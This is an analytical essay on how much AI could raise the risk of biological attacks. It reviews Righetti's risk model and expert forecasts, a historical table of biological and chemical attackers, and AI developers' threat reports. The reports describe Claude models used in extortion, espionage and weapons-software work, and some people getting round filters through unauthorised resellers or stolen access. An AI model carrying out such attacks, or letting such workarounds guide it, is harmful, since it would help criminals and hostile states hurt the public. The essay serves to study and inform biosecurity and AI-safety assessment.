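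Before the AI system is available, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk, although STEM graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. Righetti thinks people with doctorates are twenty times as likely as the graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. Once the system is available, the graduates account for most of the risk. An assessor would therefore study trained biologists to understand who is dangerous today, and STEM graduates to understand what AI might change.

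The headline result combines the ten-point increase with three other assumptions. Righetti doubles the doctorate holders' success rate, multiplies the success rate of the least educated group by ten, and doubles the rate at which people without doctorates try. He reasons that an AI system good enough to teach graduates would help others too, and that better odds would tempt more people. With his central inputs, raising only the graduates' laboratory success would bring the annual chance to about 0.5%, so roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from assumptions that the trial of STEM graduates would not test.

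Righetti's own sensitivity analysis shows the same effect on expected deaths. They stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate is raised, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts is raised, to one per million. If both are raised, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

The report also gives the graduates' chance of overcoming practical obstacles as 50% in the text but 26% or 33% in the tables. Several tables label the figure as the share of people "caught or stopped", although the calculation uses it as the share who get through. Using 50% instead of 26% would nearly double the graduates' contribution. The error is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it could mislead anyone who reuses the numbers.

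### Patience and willingness

The 1% laboratory success rate for graduates is an average over people who would give up at different times. In a survey that Righetti used, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Few would continue that long, yet those who would put in at least six months account for about 85% of the expected successes. An AI system that helped only the most patient graduates would affect few people, so to raise the average much, it would have to help those who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

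The "STEM graduate" archetype combines a large group with almost no chance of success and a small, persistent group with a real chance. Two graduates with the same degree could differ more in their chance of success than a typical graduate and a typical biologist do.

The rate of attempts is much harder to estimate, and Righetti compared several kinds of evidence for it. Past plots suggested about two comparable cases among STEM graduates in 30 years, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Assassination attempts on US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. The highest answer would mean 2,000 attempts a year among 20 million graduates, and Righetti thought that some respondents had probably misunderstood the question. He settled on 0.03 per million, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3.

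Righetti gave people with doctorates a higher rate of attempts because they are more likely to know that such an attack is possible and may be more willing to start a project they expect to finish. Both reasons are plausible, but they make intent depend partly on skill, so an AI system that makes people more capable could also make them more willing. Righetti's scenario includes this effect for graduates by doubling their attempts, but leaves the rate for doctorate holders unchanged even though their chance of success doubles too.

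The model treats the harm from a success as the same for all three groups. Righetti's reviewers disagreed, expecting the chance of starting an epidemic to vary with the attacker's training. He also suggests that later work could consider whether more sophisticated attackers would cause deadlier epidemics. As the invented example shows, a difference in harm can make a small group of experts the larger risk.

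### What forecasters expect

Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed Righetti's model. They included Kathleen Vogel, whose interviews with the poliovirus researchers had shown how much written methods leave out. The reviewers' median estimates had the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's own. However, they had read a draft with his estimates before giving theirs, which weakens the support their agreement gives his model. Their individual answers also differed so much that some pairs of 90% ranges did not overlap.

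For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

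The fivefold increase resembles Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two studies measured different things. The institute's headline question does not specify an attacker, so a respondent could have been thinking of a lone biologist, a terrorist group or a government. The question also counts only epidemics at least ten times as deadly as the smallest in Righetti's model. Two experts could both answer 1.5% with different attackers in mind, and they would then disagree about which safeguards to buy.

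Other questions in the survey did specify the attacker. Righetti combined the experts' answers about persistence and success to calculate an overall laboratory success rate of about 11% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and about 1% for STEM graduates. These answers are more useful than the headline forecast to anyone planning an uplift trial, because an experiment could prove them wrong.

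The Boston laboratory trial provided one such check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the generalists predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the results. Their forecasts also moved closer together once they knew the results and one another's views, though people can converge on a wrong answer.

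The forecasters expected that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of an outbreak would only double. Righetti's inputs suggest one possible reason. People without doctorates account for about a quarter of the risk in his baseline. If their success rate rose fivefold and nothing else changed, their contribution would grow from about 0.25 to 1.25 times the baseline total, and the total risk would double. The forecasters were considering a different set of attacks, so the match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a large benefit to novices can produce a much smaller increase in the total risk.

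### Numbers that nobody can check

The main objection to these estimates is that there is no record of attacks to test them against. Anterola and colleagues point out that cybercrime analysts can compare their assumptions with reports of real break-ins. They argue that nobody can observe the equivalent for sophisticated biological attacks: the number of attempts, the chance of completing every stage, or the harm from a success. They describe the estimates for each stage as "structured expert priors", meaning organised judgements untested against outcomes.

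Even the few known attempts may be a poor guide to risk. Public records show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that they thought more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, an estimate based on public cases would be too low by a factor of 30. Motives can also change quickly after a political event or a widely reported attack, so even an accurate count of past attempts might give a bad forecast.

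Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and the political scientist John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached sharply different conclusions. Experts in a 2005 survey put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that neither outcome could have refuted.

The modellers reply that governments and developers have to decide about safeguards anyway, and will rely on hidden guesses if nobody writes them down. Righetti argues that a simple model lets people see which assumption they disagree about, and an online version lets them substitute their own numbers. Anterola and colleagues are more cautious, using the formula to identify which measurements are missing and declining to estimate attempts or deaths for biological attacks.

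I find the reply convincing as a defence of writing down the assumptions, but less so as a defence of any particular result. Comparing the risk with and without AI seems safer than relying on either estimate alone, because some errors cancel out. If every group is ten times less likely to try than Righetti assumes, both his estimates fall tenfold, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven.

That protection fails when the error affects only one archetype. If people without doctorates were a tenth as likely to try as assumed, and the assumption about everyone else were unchanged, the same AI system would multiply the risk by less than three. The size of AI's effect therefore depends heavily on how willing novices are to attempt an attack compared with experts, and no uplift trial can measure that. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be able to narrow this uncertainty because they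 have information about plots that never became public.

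## Who past attackers were, compared with the archetypes

Righetti's estimate of how often STEM graduates attempt an attack draws on about two past cases in 30 years. The public record is limited, and most writers cite the same few incidents. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, an online course, lists six commonly cited incidents and says that few terrorists have considered biological agents and fewer have seriously tried to use them.

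The table compares six well-known or recent cases on the traits that a label such as "novice" lumps together. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo has two rows because it ran separate biological and chemical programmes. The row on the anthrax letters follows the FBI's account, and the row on Gujarat gives allegations that no court had ruled on by August 2026.

| Case | Formal training | Relevant practice | Institutional access | People | Money | Time | Outcome |
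|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.I.S.E., Chicago, 1972 | Two college students | One had some laboratory experience | A hospital laboratory | Two leaders, a handful of recruits | Very little | Months | Arrests before any attack |
| Rajneeshees, Oregon, 1984 | A nurse and a laboratory technician | Routine clinical work | The commune's own medical laboratory | Perhaps a dozen, in a commune of thousands | Ample | Months | 751 people ill, no deaths |
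| Aum, biological, 1990–95 | Lead biologist trained in virology | Little with bacteria | The cult's own laboratories | A small team in a cult of thousands | Very large | About five years, on and off | Attempted attacks, no known deaths |
| Aum, chemical, 1993–95 | Chemists and engineers | Graduate research in chemistry | A purpose-built plant | Dozens | Very large | About two years | About 20 deaths, many more injured |
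| Al-Qaeda, biological, about 1999–2001 | A microbiologist and a biology graduate | Ordinary laboratory work | A small laboratory in Afghanistan | A few | A few thousand dollars at first | About two years | No known weapon; war ended the work |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Doctorate in microbiology | About 20 years with the organism | A leading army laboratory | One | His employer's resources | Weeks | Five deaths, 17 others ill |
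| Gujarat, India, 2025 | A doctor, with a tailor and a student | None reported | A laboratory at home | Three, plus handlers abroad | Some from abroad | Unclear | Arrests before any attack |

### Students in Chicago and a commune in Oregon

Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, the two students behind R.I.S.E., hoped to kill most of humanity and repopulate the world with a chosen few. Of the past attackers, they come closest to the novice in developers' lower thresholds. They were young, short of money and only partly educated, and neither had the degree that Anthropic gives as its example of a novice's background. But Pera had worked in a hospital laboratory, and the Boston trial would have excluded him as too experienced if he had spent more than two weeks on the relevant techniques.

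According to *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of twentieth-century cases for the US National Defense University, the group was "on the verge" of spreading several agents when police arrested its leaders. Nobody can check this, because members of the group had gone to the authorities and the plot ended before anyone learned whether what the students had grown would have hurt people.

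The Rajneeshees, a religious commune, gave 751 people food poisoning to try to keep other voters at home during a county election. A nurse, Ma Anand Puja, led the effort and relied on a trained laboratory technician. Neither fits any of Zhang's categories, because both had practical skill that novices lack but not the advanced theoretical knowledge that defines sub-experts and experts. Puja's technician was nearly the opposite of the person the archetypes are built around, a science graduate who has read a great deal but never done lab work.

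The harm the commune caused is also an imperfect measure of its abilities, because it reflects the group's aims as well as its skill. Carus reports that the group considered a more dangerous disease and rejected it because an outbreak would attract too much attention.

The commune's clinic mattered more than its wealth. A medical laboratory gave the group equipment, a trained employee and a legitimate reason to have both. An organisation that rich would rank near the top of Righetti's scale, but the work needed only two people with ordinary health-service jobs.

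### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo is the best real example of a well-resourced team. It had thousands of followers and a lot of money, and it was good at recruiting scientists. Hideo Murai, who directed its technical work, had done graduate work in physics and worked in a steel company's research department. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological programme the most extensive known outside a government.

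That programme failed, and in 2001 Carus thought too little was known to explain why. The main study since then, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). These former leaders were the only people who could describe the work from the inside, but they were recalling events from more than 15 years earlier, and those on death row may have had reasons to play down their own part.

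One explanation is that the cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology, while much of the work involved bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo's education would count as relevant under any threshold, but he lacked practice in bacteriology. No developer's description of an attacker distinguishes a virologist from a bacteriologist.

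Aum's chemical weapons programme did much better than its biological one. Its chemists made a nerve agent, which the cult used to kill people in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two programmes had the same leader, money and need for secrecy, so these can't easily explain why only one killed people. But the chemists had training that matched their task, and the task was probably easier. We can't tell from this case how much each difference mattered. Danzig thinks chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

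Even Aum's chemical programme struggled. An accident in the summer of 1994 closed its plant, which was still out of use when the cult attacked the subway. Most of Aum's scientists were young. In autumn 1994 it tried to hire experienced Russian chemical-weapons engineers, but failed despite its wealth.

Aum would match the team in Anthropic's current upper threshold almost exactly, except that the specialist it lacked was much less rare than the kind the threshold describes. Aum might have got further with a competent bacteriologist, and there are many thousands of those. The comparison is imperfect because the threshold concerns novel weapons and Aum was trying to make known ones. Still, it suggests that a well-funded team may be held back by a lack of fairly common expertise.

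Bleek also concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Righetti's lone attackers mostly give up within months. Aum's scientists lived inside an organisation that housed them, set their work and punished dissent, which may be why they kept going for years. Besides adding labour, a large group can keep people at a task they would abandon on their own.

### Al-Qaeda's search for a scientist

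Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader and a surgeon, started a small weapons programme in Afghanistan in the late 1990s. In a 1999 memo, he wrote that the group became interested in such weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make. If he meant it, public warnings about amateurs had encouraged a more capable group to pursue these weapons.

At least two trained people worked on the biological side, a Pakistani microbiologist and Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a Californian university. Sufaat spent several months in 2001 at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion ended the work that autumn. Documents and sites that US forces found afterwards showed the beginnings of a programme, but no sign that it had produced a usable weapon.

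Sufaat had the kind of degree that Anthropic uses to illustrate a basic technical background, so he fits the novice of the lower threshold better than either of the Chicago students does. But he worked for one of the best-organised terrorist groups in the world and did not have to find his own premises, money or protection. Neither a threshold that pairs little training with few resources nor one that pairs advanced expertise with a powerful organisation would describe him well.

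"Well-resourced" is also a misleading description of the weapons project itself. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on training camps and on the attacks of September 2001, but its first budget for unconventional weapons was a few thousand dollars. RAND's tiers for the theft of AI models avoid this mistake by rating the operation rather than the organisation behind it.

### The insider and the anthrax letters

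In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for about two decades at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had done it alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Department of Justice closed the case in 2010.

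A court therefore never tested the evidence. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The genetic results were consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove it. The committee was not asked to decide whether he was guilty, and the FBI had also relied on other evidence, such as the late hours he spent alone in the laboratory around the time of the letters.

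If the FBI was right, Ivins was close to the lone operator whom Tucker and Zilinskas described, as they suspected in 2006. He had the skill, no accomplices and apparently a personal grievance. He differed in where he worked, which gave him a national programme's equipment without his needing its money or staff. On Righetti's scale, a lone attacker with a doctorate has at best the use of a university facility, and only the largest teams have anything like an army biodefence laboratory.

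The deadliest biological attack in the table would also fall outside the thresholds that AI developers use most. Ivins was too expert for the lower thresholds and was not seeking the novel weapon that the upper ones require. This may not be a serious flaw, because an AI model would probably have added little to what he already knew. But the thresholds, which show where AI could add danger, are a poor guide to where the danger has come from.

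If the FBI was wrong, almost everything in that row of the table changes except the outcome. The culprit would probably still have needed training and access to a good laboratory, but could have had help or a different motive, so an assessor should not build an archetype on this case alone.

### Ricin plots in Gujarat and Derby

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad with a medical degree from China. They accuse him of preparing to poison crowds with ricin, a plant toxin, on behalf of Islamic State. Asianet Newsable's *Terror Plot Foiled in Gujarat* identifies his two alleged helpers as a 20-year-old tailor and a 23-year-old student.

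India's National Investigation Agency charged all three in May 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, the agency alleges that foreign handlers directed the men and promised the doctor command of Islamic State in South Asia, and that he turned his home into a secret laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* adds that the student handled recruitment and contact with the handlers, and the tailor helped with reconnaissance and logistics.

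By Zhang's definitions, Mohiuddin would be a sub-expert at most, although a headline about a doctor making a biological weapon suggests an expert. Medical school teaches people to treat patients, and none of these reports mentions any experience of producing toxins. According to *અમદાવાદ* (Chavda, 2026), a report in the newspaper Gujarat Samachar, a court refused him bail in August 2026, partly on the ground that a professional doctor could not be unaware of how serious ricin is. That reasoning is about whether he knew the danger, not whether he could have made the toxin.

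Press reports differ on whether the doctor had made any ricin, and on whether police arrested him on 7, 8 or 9 November. An officer told Asianet Newsable that the doctor had allegedly been producing ricin in large quantities. NewsX's *Gujarat ISIS Plot Foiled* (2025) reported at about the same time that investigators were still trying to find out whether the suspects had made any. Early police claims in terrorism cases deserve caution, and later reports of the charges do not settle whether the suspects made ricin.

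If the allegations are true, Google DeepMind's phrase "low to medium resourced actors" fits these men reasonably well. Unlike the usual novice, though, they were organised, so the doctor did not have to find his own helpers, cash or weapons. He was also carrying pistols when police stopped his car, so he had another way to kill people if the toxin failed.

A British case from 2016 followed a similar pattern. Munir Mohammed, a factory worker in Derby, planned an attack with Rowaida El-Hassan, a trained pharmacist he had met online. They first considered ricin but, even with her help, turned to a bomb. A court convicted them in 2018. Mohammed supplied the plan and El-Hassan the scientific education, a combination that Karnofsky fears AI could make unnecessary.

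### What the larger counts show

Famous cases are a bad sample because they are famous for having gone unusually far. Binder and Ackerman similarly complained that most of the academic literature relied on theory or a few prominent incidents. Their paper *Pick Your POICN* (2019) introduced a database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017 in which violent groups or individuals sought or used CBRN weapons.

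Carus had tried something similar for biological agents alone. Of 180 confirmed non-state cases through 2000, he found perpetrators with scientific or medical training in 23 and without it in 36. He couldn't tell in the other 121. Trained perpetrators therefore account for 39% of the cases with known backgrounds. But 91 of the unknown cases were anthrax threats, mostly hoaxes, and Carus thinks untrained people were probably behind all of them. Counting those cases as untrained lowers the trained share to 15%. The right figure depends on whether someone who sends a hoax threat counts as an attacker.

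Training mattered more for getting results. Perpetrators without it obtained an agent in only five or six of 36 cases (Carus gives both numbers) and used one once, when a prisoner attacked a guard. In 16 of the 23 cases with trained perpetrators, they included a physician or someone with the equivalent of a doctorate in microbiology. One of the most harmful of them was a Japanese doctor who infected at least 66 people before his arrest in 1966.

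Some attackers who lacked training recruited an expert. Carus describes two murders, in 1910 and 1933, in which a man who wanted a relative dead paid or persuaded a physician to do the technical work. So attackers have been able to find willing experts, at least for killing one person, but far fewer physicians would agree to help with a massacre.

In past cases, lone attackers and terrorists were mostly different people. Carus counted 43 cases with a single perpetrator, of whom 37 were criminals with motives such as revenge or money. None was a terrorist, though he could not establish how many perpetrators there were in 19 of his 27 terrorist cases. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the University of Maryland's current records, which show the same split for all CBRN weapons. Formal groups account for 64% of 593 mainly ideological events, and individuals for 14%. In a set of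 71 criminal events, individuals account for 87%.

The attacker in Righetti's model is a lone terrorist who wants a large death toll, which combines the criminal's way of working with the terrorist group's ambition. Many past attackers had one of these traits, but very few had both. An AI system that replaced colleagues might make the combination more common, but any estimate of its historical attempt rate has to be based on a tiny number of cases.

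Binder's team has also recorded what is publicly known about 541 individuals. It could establish the education of only 148.

| Highest level of education | People |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 5 |
| High school | 38 |
| Some undergraduate study | 51 |
| Some postgraduate study | 54 |
| Unknown | 393 |

On these figures, 71% of the people with known backgrounds had been to university. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because reporters are more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one. Medicine, including pharmacology, was the most common field. Yet Binder concludes overall that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. Both findings can be true because a degree may not provide the skill that a particular weapon requires, as the cases of the Gujarat doctor and Aum's virologist show.

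Low education has not always limited the harm. Twelve people in the database each killed at least five others on their own, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Most people in the database pursued chemicals, so it provides weak evidence about what an untrained person could do with biology. A more relevant finding is that sophisticated biological plots were extremely rare and came only from criminals who involved insiders.

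Some of the most active attackers have no counterpart in AI developers' policies. At least 122 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in Binder's main database took place during insurgencies in countries such as Iraq, Cambodia and Syria. An insurgent army may control territory and have years to improve its methods, but its members have little scientific training. These groups have mostly used chemical weapons and have shown hardly any serious interest in biological ones. Binder thinks researchers have neglected them by treating them as ordinary terrorists.

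Education also seems to be a poor predictor of who will try. Maryland Today, the university's news site, reports that an exploratory study by Guarrieri and Meisel compared extremists who had pursued chemical or biological weapons with other extremists and found no evidence that education made a difference. Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates. The study doesn't support this assumption, but it doesn't refute it either, because it looked only at people who were already extremists and at education in general.

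### The cases nobody has counted

A plot enters these databases only if someone discovers it, recognises it and talks about it in public. Health officials thoroughly investigated the outbreak caused by the Rajneeshees, the largest biological attack in the table, but a state report blamed careless restaurant workers. The police had no credible evidence of a deliberate attack until a year later, when the commune was breaking up and former members began to talk. If the commune had held together, the outbreak might still be recorded as an accident.

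Japanese investigators likewise learned of Aum's biological programme only after the subway attack, and outsiders found the documents on al-Qaeda's programme because of a war. In each case, outsiders discovered the biological work through an unrelated collapse or the group's other crimes. Carus concluded that intelligence and police agencies are unlikely to notice such work in advance.

The databases contain more cases from countries whose governments publish more. About a third of Binder's identified individuals operated in the United States, which he attributes mainly to open courts and detailed reporting. China has 24 events over 35 years, 22 of them from 1998, when the government announced a series of attacks by one group. Attackers in China are unlikely to have been so active in one year and almost absent in the rest.

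Abandoned plots are even harder to find. Binder's team knows of 32, and in at least 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2017, plotters working for Islamic State in Sydney dropped a chemical plot, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before police stopped them. Binder suspects that some people who carried out ordinary bombings had earlier considered CBRN weapons and given up without anyone finding out.

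These gaps bias the record in different directions. The record would omit attackers skilful enough to pass off an outbreak as natural, which would make past attackers look too amateurish. It would also omit people who read about a weapon for a week and lost interest, who are probably much more numerous. Including them would lower novices' apparent success rate and raise their apparent rate of attempts.

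The researchers' rules also leave people out. Carus excluded health workers who poisoned patients with drugs with ordinary medical uses, because such workers have access that terrorists lack. This is sensible for a study of terrorism, but it makes trained insiders look rarer among poisoners than they are.

### Whether the record applies to attackers with AI

None of the people in the table had a chatbot, so their failures may be a poor guide to what similar attackers could do now. Aum's biologist worked outside his own field and had few people to ask. Today he could ask a model that outscores specialists on written virology questions. If the lack of an adviser was what held such groups back, their record would lead us to underestimate a group that has a chatbot.

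Alarming events have also led people to overestimate the threat. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. No such attack occurred in that time. There are so few cases that people can cite a precedent for almost any forecast.

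The best reply to the objection is that history shows how projects fail better than it predicts how many will succeed. A lack of technical skill is the clearest explanation for only one failure in the table, that of Aum's biological programme. A chatbot would not have prevented three of the other failures. R.I.S.E. ended because its own members reported it, al-Qaeda's programme because of an invasion, and the alleged Gujarat plot because police stopped a car.

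With help from AI, a group might have needed fewer specialists, leaving fewer people who might talk to the police. This would not have helped R.I.S.E., whose leaders recruited others to join their new human race and already had the technical skill they thought they needed. It could have mattered more to al-Qaeda, which had to approach outside scientists, and to Aum, which tried to hire some abroad.

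The attacks that succeeded point to another limit on what AI could add. The Rajneeshees and, on the FBI's account, Ivins had hands-on training and a working laboratory before they planned anything. A model can advise someone who lacks these things, but it can't give them a laboratory or practice working in one. Better advice on what to attempt might greatly help people like Puja's technician, who could already do the bench work, but it would probably have helped Ivins very little.

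Aum remains the hardest case to judge. Bleek found that failure did not discourage the cult, and a persistent group learns more from each failure if it can get an explanation of what went wrong. In the Boston trial, chatbots made mistakes that beginners could not spot, but Endo was a trained scientist and might have spotted more of them. None of the six uplift trials tested anyone like him, a researcher with laboratory experience working for months in a neighbouring field.

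## Who has been caught misusing AI systems

Most people AI developers have publicly reported for misuse are hackers, fraudsters and propagandists, who can do nearly all their work on a computer. Developers find them by examining accounts on their own services, ban them, and describe some cases in threat reports. OpenAI started publishing such reports in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025.

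### Hackers who seemed to lack the skills

The clearest examples of cyber novices come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A seller in Britain asked $400 to $1,200 on criminal forums for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built the difficult parts or fixed faults without its model Claude. However, the seller did know how to package and advertise a criminal product. Anthropic does not give the number of buyers or victims.

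Anthropic also found North Koreans holding remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. As individuals they resemble novices, but they worked for a government scheme that, according to the FBI, earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year for weapons programmes. Al-Qaeda's Yazid Sufaat similarly had modest skills and the backing of a powerful organisation.

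The evidence that the workers lacked skill is suggestive but hard to check, because Anthropic published simulated examples of their questions instead of the originals. In one example, a worker asks how to tell whether a programming language is installed, which a competent engineer might ask about an unfamiliar tool. In another, a worker asks what a smiley face means, which is better evidence about the workers' English than about their programming.

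In a third case, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month. He sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep the data private. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. But the criminal had given Claude written instructions on his preferred methods, so he may have been an experienced hacker saving himself work. AI can supply skills an attacker lacks or do tedious work for a skilled one, and the resulting attacks may look the same from the outside.

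Anthropic blurred this difference by using the heading "no-code malware" for both the British seller and a Russian-speaking developer whom it credited with strong knowledge of how Windows works.

### Spies, students and a hacktivist

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and tried to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently. That percentage measures how much work the group handed over, not whether it could have done the work without Claude, which a state-sponsored group probably could have.

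The newest collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cyber cases include Russian spies, data thieves associated with the criminal collective ShinyHunters, and a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker). The table sorts these and the earlier cases by the archetype they fit best. The judgements in the last column are not Anthropic's.

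| Case | People | Apparent skill without AI | Resources and organisation | Closest archetype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Apparently one | Low | Criminal forums | Novice |
| North Korean remote workers, 2025 | Many | Low | A government scheme | None |
| Data extortionist, 2025 | One | Unclear | No backing reported | Lone attacker of unknown skill |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | One | Unclear | Stolen access to AI | Lone attacker of unknown skill |
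| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Several, loosely connected | Mixed | Criminal markets | Criminal group |
| Group in Changsha, China, 2026 | Several, including two undergraduates | Trained | Shared tools and continuous research | Between talented student and state team |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | A group | Probably high | State sponsorship | Well-resourced team |
| Russian spies, 2026 | A group | High | Probable state backing | Well-resourced team |

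The Changsha group is particularly hard to match to a single archetype. Its two undergraduates were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company. They resemble the talented computer science undergraduate in Magic's policy, but they worked with others. The group targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not establish who, if anyone, was paying for it.

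A hacktivist who used Claude targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, broke into at least 14 of them, and built a search engine for exposing supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic treats the case as evidence that AI turns low-level activists into advanced attackers, but that depends on what this person could do before using Claude, which Anthropic doesn't report.

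Anthropic goes further and argues that intent is now the main difference between criminals and state hackers, because both have the same advanced capabilities. Its cases support only the narrower conclusion that one person can attack many victims at once. The Russian group targeted drone makers and Ukrainian officials in several ways, including by compromising companies that run hotel wifi. The hacktivist did nothing that shows a comparable ability to reach well-protected people. Anthropic also reports that some of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a human directed every step.

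OpenAI and Google have mostly described attackers using AI to commit familiar crimes faster. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, as saying in November 2026 that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed weaknesses, but at much greater speed and scale. In one exception earlier in 2026, Google identified an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit (one that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed the attacker had developed with AI.

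In its September report, Google covers both state-backed groups and criminals and finds that people are still involved in the attacks, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes the change as one of "reach". The word is a careful choice because attackers who can try a huge number of targets have great reach even if they can only break into the undefended ones.

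Many of the fraudsters and propagandists operated much like ordinary businesses. One app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, through which it talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It also paid real people to appear on video calls. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian operation that ran a fake think-tank in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. An archetype based on one malicious person's skill fits such an organisation badly, because some of its workers have no malicious intent.

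### Two bombers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given Livelsberger publicly available information, along with warnings.

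That May, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, injuring four others. Federal prosecutors said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. They charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying Bartkus with chemicals. Park died in custody in June before he could stand trial.

Neither man fits the usual picture of a novice alone with a chatbot. Livelsberger had a long military career, which sets him apart from a student, though it doesn't make him an explosives expert. If the prosecutors were right, another person helped Bartkus with materials, which a chatbot can't provide. Breivik succeeded without a chatbot, and the records of the two men's questions show what they wanted to know but not whether they would have failed without the answers.

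### Weapons engineers and working biologists

Both bombers used conventional explosives. Anthropic describes six other cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the groups or individuals used Claude to develop weapons software, and they already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. The team in Yemen was working on missiles and used Claude in place of human software engineers. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

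Five biology cases in Anthropic's report come closest to CBRN cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. All five cases involve working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim they intended harm.

In one case, virologists asked for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful, to be carried out at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked those requests. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with some of Anthropic's weaker models about experiments on bird flu, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used a stronger model to draft a whole grant application on a different family of viruses in about an hour. The remaining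 two cases involve toxin projects that researchers presented as largely medical.

These scientists have training, laboratories and, in several cases, state support, so they are much closer to the attackers described in upper risk thresholds than to the novice described in lower ones. But using AI to draft an application faster is very different from using it to replace a world-leading specialist.

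These scientists' intentions are also uncertain. Anthropic treats hidden identities and deliberately vague descriptions of research as warning signs, but it does not offer its models where these scientists work, so they had to conceal their location even for harmless research. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

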